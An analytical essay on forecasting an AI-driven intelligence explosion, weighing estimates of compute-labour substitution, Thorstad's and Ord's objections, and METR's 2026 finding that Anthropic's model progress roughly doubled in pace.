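AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If AI systems supplied a thousand times as much labour but the number of chips stayed the same, research might speed up enormously or hardly at all. The size of the speedup depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits the total, and when it is zero, extra labour without extra compute is useless.

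If labour and compute start out equally important, a thousand times as much labour would raise research effort about 330-fold with σ at 2.58, but would not quite double it with σ at 0.5.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily substitute compute for people should respond by buying much more compute per employee. In the paper's baseline, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

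The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily. Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. If a company gets ten times as much research compute, but its largest model also takes ten times as much compute to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

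The two results have opposite implications. If σ is above 1, software improvements alone could produce explosive growth, provided that ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, explosive growth on fixed compute would require ideas to get easier to find as efficiency rises. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed human staff could have produced an explosion without AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

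Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would give the same σ, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The assumption also fixes the number of experiments at the largest scale, which is the input that the second version focuses on, so that version's close fit partly results from the assumption.

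Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every robustness test. However, when they changed how they calculated the price of compute, the baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1.

More data of the same kind might not show which version is right, because the two versions differ on what counts as an input. They differ on this because it is unclear whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but scaling laws show that some extrapolation already works, and more research might improve it.

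Training compute raises a related difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved much more for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals T² once efficiency exceeds the training compute, T, so better algorithms stop helping until the company gets more chips. A company that expected its compute to stay fixed would have a reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs, but nobody knows how many exist.

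### Thorstad's objections and the modellers' replies

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against forecasts of explosive growth without relying on the lack of a theory of general intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He denies that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours.

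Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas get harder to find once the easier ones have been found. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to sustain Moore's law rose 18-fold. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.

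He is right about that, but β already represents this difficulty in Jones's model. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to overcome it. Once AI systems do all the research, each doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many of them on the same chips. Progress then accelerates if the return to research is above 1 and nothing else limits it.

By this measure, semiconductors are a poor example for Thorstad. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistors, so progress would have accelerated if research effort had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, as it did for Yudkowsky's researchers who ran on their own chips. It didn't, because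 doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double research effort.

The estimates for software are lower. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 across three areas of AI. They calculate that, at those values and without other bottlenecks, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about 18 months. But Tadepalli lists an estimate of 0.83 from computer chess, and most of the published ranges include 1. These estimates therefore don't settle whether Thorstad's objection defeats the forecast.

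AI systems may also run out of ideas sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to human labour, which cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only suggestive, but evidence of this kind could show that past returns to human research overstate what AI researchers would achieve.

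Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. As in the earlier example with 100 research tasks, automating nine-tenths of the work would make the whole process only ten times as fast.

This figure assumes that abundant work on some tasks can't make up at all for scarce work on others. Tadepalli's baseline assumes that it partly can, and that people move to the tasks AI systems can't do. Under those assumptions, research could go about 370 times as fast with 90% of tasks automated and unlimited AI labour. That number depends on an elasticity he took from a model of the wider economy. The elasticity's plausible range goes down to zero, at which point Thorstad's tenfold limit applies again. The limit also rises as AI systems learn to do more tasks. Chan and colleagues admit there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

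Some bottlenecks could stop an acceleration soon after it starts. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, of which AI systems can improve only one. If each part uses half the compute, cutting one part's compute to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, with fast progress on whatever AI systems are good at until the remaining parts limit it.

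Thorstad's claim that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs is less persuasive. He cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in chess and Go Elo ratings. But Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Elo ratings are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in those odds.

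The ECI is similar, since exponential growth in compute raises it at a steady rate. Self-improvement depends on how much each additional point increases research effort. If that increase is a fixed percentage, a steadily rising ECI produces exponential growth in research effort.

Thorstad's objections are strongest against growth that continues over many orders of magnitude. Most of them are consistent with a self-sustaining acceleration that lasts two years and then ends. He also makes a good point against the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that gains in intelligence always bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supported this with one comparison, between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that an observation from the early days of computing can't show that the relation will hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

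### The time each generation takes

Ord turns this complaint about local evidence into mathematics. Suppose that capability, A, grows at a rate that depends only on its current level:

dA/dt = f(A)

A small increase dA then takes time dA/f(A). Adding these times from the starting level to infinity gives the total time, ∫ dA/f(A). If f(A) is A², the total is finite, so capability becomes infinite by a definite date. If f(A) is A, growth is exponential and the total is infinite.

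Most recent models, like Hoffman's formula, use a power of A, so any growth faster than exponential also reaches infinity in finite time. But if f(A) is A × log(A), growth is faster than exponential and capability stays finite at every date. In Tadepalli's model, lasting acceleration and infinite growth have the same condition, and Ord's example shows that this results from the choice of equation.

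The equations also treat feedback as continuous, while AI systems improve in steps. Ord uses "generation time" for the time it takes to go round the feedback loop once. If each generation raises capability by a finite amount, capability can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many generations finish before then. If the nth generation takes time T(n), the sum T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … must therefore be finite. The gains from all the generations must also add up to infinity, or capability would approach a ceiling. If both conditions hold, capability passes every finite level before that date.

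The generation time therefore has to shrink towards zero quickly enough, as the two series of doubling times in the first section show. Halving it each round is quick enough, even if each generation adds only one unit of capability, but shrinking it to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its original length is too slow, however large the gains.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Training runs for leading models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Companies can shorten the loop by improving a model after its main training run, but every such method takes some time.

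A minimum generation time rules out a strict explosion, as the fixed delay for building and testing chips did, but it still allows very fast growth. Suppose each generation takes three months and adds A² to capability A, which starts at 1. The continuous equation reaches infinity after three months. With discrete generations, capability is 2 after three months, then rises to 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after 15 months. Ord expects growth to speed up as AI systems take over the research and shorten the loop, then to settle into a faster but steady exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally to plateau. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no explosion, would produce a decade of progress each year.

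He also shows that measurements over a limited range can't settle whether growth will become infinite, because the sums depend on what happens at every later level. So neither the loop strength of 0.56 nor a higher measurement, such as 1.2, would show how strong the feedback will be at later levels. Ord still counts such measurements as some evidence, and recommends also tracking how the elasticity changes and how long each generation takes. His conclusion is close to premise 2b, but it limits how far ahead one can forecast and doesn't make a theory of intelligence necessary for forecasting the next few steps.

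### Claims about intelligence in disguise

Many inputs to these models are facts about companies and computers, not about the nature of intelligence. They include the length of a training run, the number of staff, the budget for experiments and the past growth of algorithmic efficiency, and better records would improve the estimates.

The loop strength doesn't depend on the ECI's scale, even though the index seems to bring intelligence into the forecast. If Epoch AI stretched the index so that every model scored twice as many points, doubling efficiency would raise a model's score by nine points instead of 4.5, but each point would add half as much to the logarithm of research effort. The loop strength would still be 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues use the index only to connect efficiency with research, so it needn't measure intelligence correctly.

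The model has to link ECI scores reliably to usefulness for research, and that link depends on a claim about intelligence. A company can gain an ECI point by improving its general training methods or by training a model on problems like those in the benchmarks. The calculation treats the two points as equally useful for research. That would be reasonable if a single general ability lay behind success at many tasks, as g is supposed to do in people. If abilities are more separate, a forecaster has to measure research ability itself. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

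Another claim of this kind is that quantity can substitute for quality. Whether a million copies of a mediocre researcher can do what one brilliant researcher does is a question about minds, but γ reduces the answer to a single number. Tadepalli avoids this assumption for research as a whole but, as he acknowledges, makes it within each task, where he counts a cheap, adequate AI system the same as an expensive, excellent one. He also measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes. Proving a theorem may take an expert an afternoon and cleaning a dataset a month, yet on his assumption any system that can clean the dataset can also prove the theorem.

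Forecasters who assume constant elasticities far beyond existing systems are making a claim about intelligence. Within the range of the data, the 9% or so that each ECI point adds to research effort is a rough observation. Assuming that each point will still add 9% when AI systems are much better than any human researcher means assuming how much there is to gain from being more intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that these "returns to intelligence" are poorly understood.

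Whether labour can replace compute is partly a question about intelligence. In the second version of their model, Whitfill and Wu include a number, x, for how much a company gains by extrapolating from small experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, which amounts to assuming that AI systems will be no better than people at this kind of extrapolation. If better researchers could keep raising x, they could get around the shortage of compute even with σ close to zero.

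A company could test this assumption now by giving people and AI systems the same results from small training runs, asking them which method will work best at a larger scale, and then training the larger models to see who was right. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. If that advantage extends to large training runs and grows as models improve, the estimate of −0.10 will understate what AI researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips.

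## What the measurements of 2026 support without a theory

The loop strength of 0.56 in the last section depends on what Anthropic's engineers said about their own productivity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a much closer look by outsiders. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, where they held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and that METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models.

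METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The measurement bears directly on premise 2b because METR took it while AI systems were taking over research work, so it covers the new process as well as the old one.

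### How solid the doubling is

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied the method of analysis, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

Bot Mutiny gives METR's two readings of that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first reading is right, the acceleration is smaller than it appears. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 21 points in the past year and 11 points per year before that. Progress would have sped up by a factor of 1.9. If the true earlier figure was 15, the factor would be only 1.4. Running the old models again on the same tests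 would largely settle which reading is right.

Outsiders who look only at public models see less of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of those unreleased models between July and October.

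The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had played a large role in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Human researchers could have produced that acceleration with one good idea, without help from AI.

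Outsiders cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster.

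The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public statements had been cautious. In its public risk report of August, the company described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the public version understated the acceleration.

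None of these doubts is about the nature of intelligence. Anthropic could reduce most of them by publishing records it already has. It could better estimate AI's share of the acceleration by withholding its newest model from randomly chosen projects for a month, though that would slow its progress somewhat.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological anchors forecast, thinks the doubling is more significant than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Some of her colleagues at METR worked on the assessment, but she took no part in it and had not seen the unredacted version.

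Cotra starts from effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If each factor used to triple every year, effective compute grew ninefold a year, and doubling that pace means 81-fold growth. If training compute still only triples, efficiency has to grow 27-fold (3³), which is three times its old pace. If efficiency had contributed twice as much as compute to past growth, it would need to grow at only 2.5 times its old pace. Cotra's range is about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

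Her next assumption is that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally:

research effort = √(labour × experiment compute)

If AI adds only labour, a threefold rise in research effort takes nine times as much labour, so her range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9. Finally, she allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She puts the speed-up in labour needed after several months of faster progress at very roughly ten.

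Squaring makes the answer very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration and that compute and efficiency used to contribute equally, and it leaves out the last step:

| Overall pace compared with before | Pace of algorithmic progress | Speed-up in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

The square root is also an assumption, corresponding to an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly 1. Tripling research productivity would take about 5.8 times as much labour with Whitfill and Wu's baseline σ of 2.58, and about 10.7 times as much with their lower figure of 0.89. With a σ of 0.5, no amount of extra labour could even double research productivity.

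METR's finding is therefore some evidence about σ. If AI labour doubled Anthropic's overall pace while experiment compute grew as before, σ can't be as low as 0.5, at least if labour and compute started out equally important. But σ could still be that low if AI systems also helped researchers learn more from each experiment or get more work out of each chip. Anthropic could say which of these happened.

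Cotra's last step deserves more attention than she gives it. Take the lower end of her range, where algorithmic progress doubles, and suppose that efficiency used to triple every year and that the return to research is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. After t years at the new pace, efficiency is 3^t times as high as it would have been, and the next improvement is harder to find by the same factor. Research effort must then be 2 × 3^t times its old path, and the speed-up in labour must be

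(2 × 3^t)² = 4 × 9^t

The requirement at the lower end of her range is 4 at the start, about 7 after three months, 12 after six months and 36 after a year. At the upper end, it reaches 27 after three months. So under these assumptions, a figure of ten fits an acceleration that is fairly small or that AI has driven for only a few months. If the return to research is 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the requirement at the lower end is only about 13 after a year.

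Cotra notes that ten is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. But METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and a gain for one person doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and cited research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

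Code output provides a better check. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), writing for himself, infers that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, though other METR researchers disagree. If, for illustration, 1% more code leads to 0.5% more research, then eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. But Kwa assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. If a line written with AI is worth half as much, the result falls to 2. This evidence supports a substantial speed-up, but not a tenfold one.

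### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra writes in a subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The halving series from the first section shows how this could happen so quickly. In the past 12 months, Anthropic has made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace. If each further two years' worth takes half as long as the one before, any amount of progress fits into the next year. If the pace instead stays at double, the next year brings two more years' worth of progress, which need not lead to anything dramatic.

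A doubled pace is consistent with both outcomes. In the example above, the speed-up in labour has to grow ninefold a year, doubling about every four months, to keep algorithmic progress at twice its old rate. For progress to compound, the speed-up has to grow even faster. In the Slack polls, the latest reported gain was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That suggests rapid growth, but two weak measurements are a poor basis for estimating its rate.

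METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is at most tentative support for Cotra's extrapolation, because METR's view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in its latest one. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis.

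A theory of general intelligence would help here, because the forecast extrapolates from systems that assist researchers to systems far beyond any researcher, and assumes that each gain in capability will keep speeding up research by at least as much as the last. Measurements can support this assumption for the next generation or two, but not for the whole extrapolation. The forecast can still be tested without a theory, because it has a deadline. If Anthropic's pace is still only about double its old rate in November 2027, the extrapolation will have failed.

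### Naam's weaker loop

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam had reached a very different conclusion in September 2026, on the blog Noahpinion. He estimated that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times as strong as it was just to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress compared with other technologies, but no sudden explosion. He says he could be wrong and that the greatest need is for better data.

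Naam's estimate corresponds to a loop strength, s, of 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale of the last section, where 1 is the threshold. Progress would eventually settle at 1/(1 − s) times its pace without the loop, which is only about 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. This holds for overall capability even while training compute keeps growing, provided that compute and efficiency affect the ECI equally.

If METR is right about the doubling and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.8, which corresponds to a loop strength of 0.44. With the same 80% share, overall accelerations of 1.3 and 3 would give strengths of 0.19 and 0.62.

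The later data count against Naam's estimate but don't refute it, because METR's lowest figure matches his highest. They also give Cotra only limited support, because even the top of METR's range leaves the loop below the threshold.

This conversion is crude. It can overstate the loop's strength when a new coding agent raises the pace for a few months through a single jump in productivity, and understate it when the loop has strengthened too recently to have had its full effect. Over the next year or two of scores, a steadily rising pace would favour Cotra, a pace that falls back below about 1.25 would favour Naam, and a pace that settles near 1.8 would favour neither.

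Others, like Naam, had expected a weak effect. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. People who study the question full-time misjudged it within a single year, which is a reason to widen the error bars in both directions.

### Working alone and working with help

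Naam's best evidence comes from OpenAI, which reported how often its models completed internal research tasks without human help. The models succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, their success rate fell to 80% at a task length of roughly 15 minutes, and July's results were similar to those of earlier months.

Benchmarks suggest that models can complete much longer tasks than OpenAI's internal figure of about 15 minutes. METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam also used Epoch AI's rule of thumb that the time horizon doubles with every five ECI points to estimate horizons of about 4 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. These estimates are 16 and 44 times OpenAI's internal figure, though Naam acknowledges that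 the comparison isn't like-for-like because the tasks differ.

Models this unreliable could still double a company's pace, because an assistant can be very useful without being able to work alone. METR was told that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people. Suppose a task takes a researcher 15 minutes. If she needs two minutes to give it to a model and check the result, and has to do it herself 14% of the time, she spends 2 + 0.14 × 15, or about 4.1 minutes on average. She therefore does such tasks more than three times as fast.

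OpenAI's figures are therefore weak evidence against METR's estimate, but better evidence about what happens later, because a process that no longer needs people would have to complete many long tasks in sequence. Naam points out that in a chart of Anthropic's research, Claude collaborates on or leads over 90% of tasks but completes none autonomously. But in a forecast that thezvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates Anthropic's data on the same question and predicts that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

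Todd and Naam can both be right about the present. They disagree about whether the share of fully autonomous work, which was still zero, will soon rise as the other shares have. A trend in assisted work can't show whether it will, just as Moore's transistor counts couldn't show what would happen to clock speeds. METR reported some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. A company could confirm this by counting such contributions each month.

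### What the scores measure

METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks because those are what AECI covers. A program or a language model can grade such tasks, as the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR warned that progress might not have sped up on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define.

Time horizons have a similar limit. To measure them, METR times human experts on many tasks, tests each model on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50% or 80%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how this method put very different systems on a single chart. The easiest tasks were small software steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest were research problems on which experts can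 make progress in eight hours. The article also argues that many readers wrongly took the resulting trend as proof that AGI would arrive within five years.

The trend looks solid for the tasks it covers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These results are consistent, because if every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same.

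An error that grows with task length would be worse. Suppose METR's one-hour tasks are timed correctly, but the experts who did the 16-hour tasks were exceptionally good and a typical expert would need 32 hours. A series of models whose time horizon seems to have doubled four times, from one hour to 16, would then have doubled it five times. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data.

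None of this shows whether time horizons measure general capability. If they did, success on tidy coding tasks would predict success on messy research tasks of the same length, and OpenAI's figures suggest that it doesn't. A forecast depends more on whether the gap between the two stays constant. If it does, then at a growth rate of ten times a year, being 16 times behind is a delay of about 14 months, and a forecaster could correct for it by making her dates that much later.

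If the gap is widening, she can't, because the messy tasks then have a slower trend of their own. Naam's November 2026 follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Naam used little data from Anthropic because it hadn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so his trend and METR's acceleration largely come from different companies. If each company published what the other has published, we would soon know whether the two findings conflict.

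A narrow theory can also help judge how long a trend will last. *METR Time Horizons* argues that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. The reason is reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. While this uses a small share of a company's compute, the company can expand it much faster than its total compute. If it starts at 1% of compute and grows tenfold a year while the total triples, it reaches about 3% after a year, 11% after two and 37% after three. In the fourth year it would need more than the total, so its growth must slow before then.

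Like Moore's argument in 1975, this one splits a trend into its sources and identifies which of them is about to run out. It needs an account of spending but not of intelligence. Anthropic's scores showed no slowdown by October 2026, though the predicted slowdown could still come.

Measurement may soon become the main difficulty. On 20 November METR reported that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). To time longer tasks, METR has to pay experts to spend days or weeks on each one. It also becomes harder to judge whether an answer is right.

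More data could show whether the ECI and time horizons still predict usefulness for research, but not why different AI abilities have improved together so far. Similarly, g doesn't explain why different abilities correlate in people. If a theory explained why AI abilities improve together, a forecaster could use it to judge whether to expect messy skills to catch up. Until then, she can use past scores to predict future scores, but she should base forecasts of usefulness for research on direct measurements of it.

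### What researchers expect

Many people inside AI companies already expected something like this acceleration. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI systems first become very good at coding and then take on more and more of the research.

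The researchers based their predictions mostly on their experience with coding tools and where they expected those tools to go. Four mentioned the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can do. The researchers disagreed about what would happen after AI systems could work as autonomous developers. One, from a leading company, compared that point to an event horizon because he couldn't picture what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

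These numbers don't measure what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed. They found some invitees by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through recommendations, so people who consider the subject silly are probably under-represented. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as something that becomes self-sustaining, which leaves little room for the possibility that research is automated and progress then slows down.

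One prediction from the interviews has held up fairly well. Seventeen participants expected companies to keep more of their systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, and a year later METR's estimate depended on models that Anthropic had not released. This may also partly explain the split between companies and universities, since people at the companies see evidence that academics don't. Publishing that evidence would show how much of the disagreement comes from unequal access to it. The rest may come from different incentives or different views about whether results on tidy problems carry over to hard ones.

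Chan, Winter and colleagues' calculation of how fast progress would become under full automation has a more explicit basis, which is past returns to research on AI software. METR's assessment doesn't test that calculation directly, because Anthropic's research is still far from fully automated. But it tests and supports the underlying idea that AI labour speeds up progress even when training compute doesn't grow any faster.

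Whether full automation is close depends on which tasks will resist it. A company could collect the missing data on this during ordinary work by recording every task that its researchers hand to an AI system and then take back, along with the reason. If most of the reasons were bugs or missing permissions, later models and better tools would probably remove them. If researchers took back the choice of which experiment to run just as often with each new model, a forecaster would have found a bottleneck and a good reason to want a theory of that one ability.

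McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The policy's threshold is met if progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. They may be using different baselines. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but according to Infobae, it warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, so twice that rate might not be twice the fastest sustained rate.
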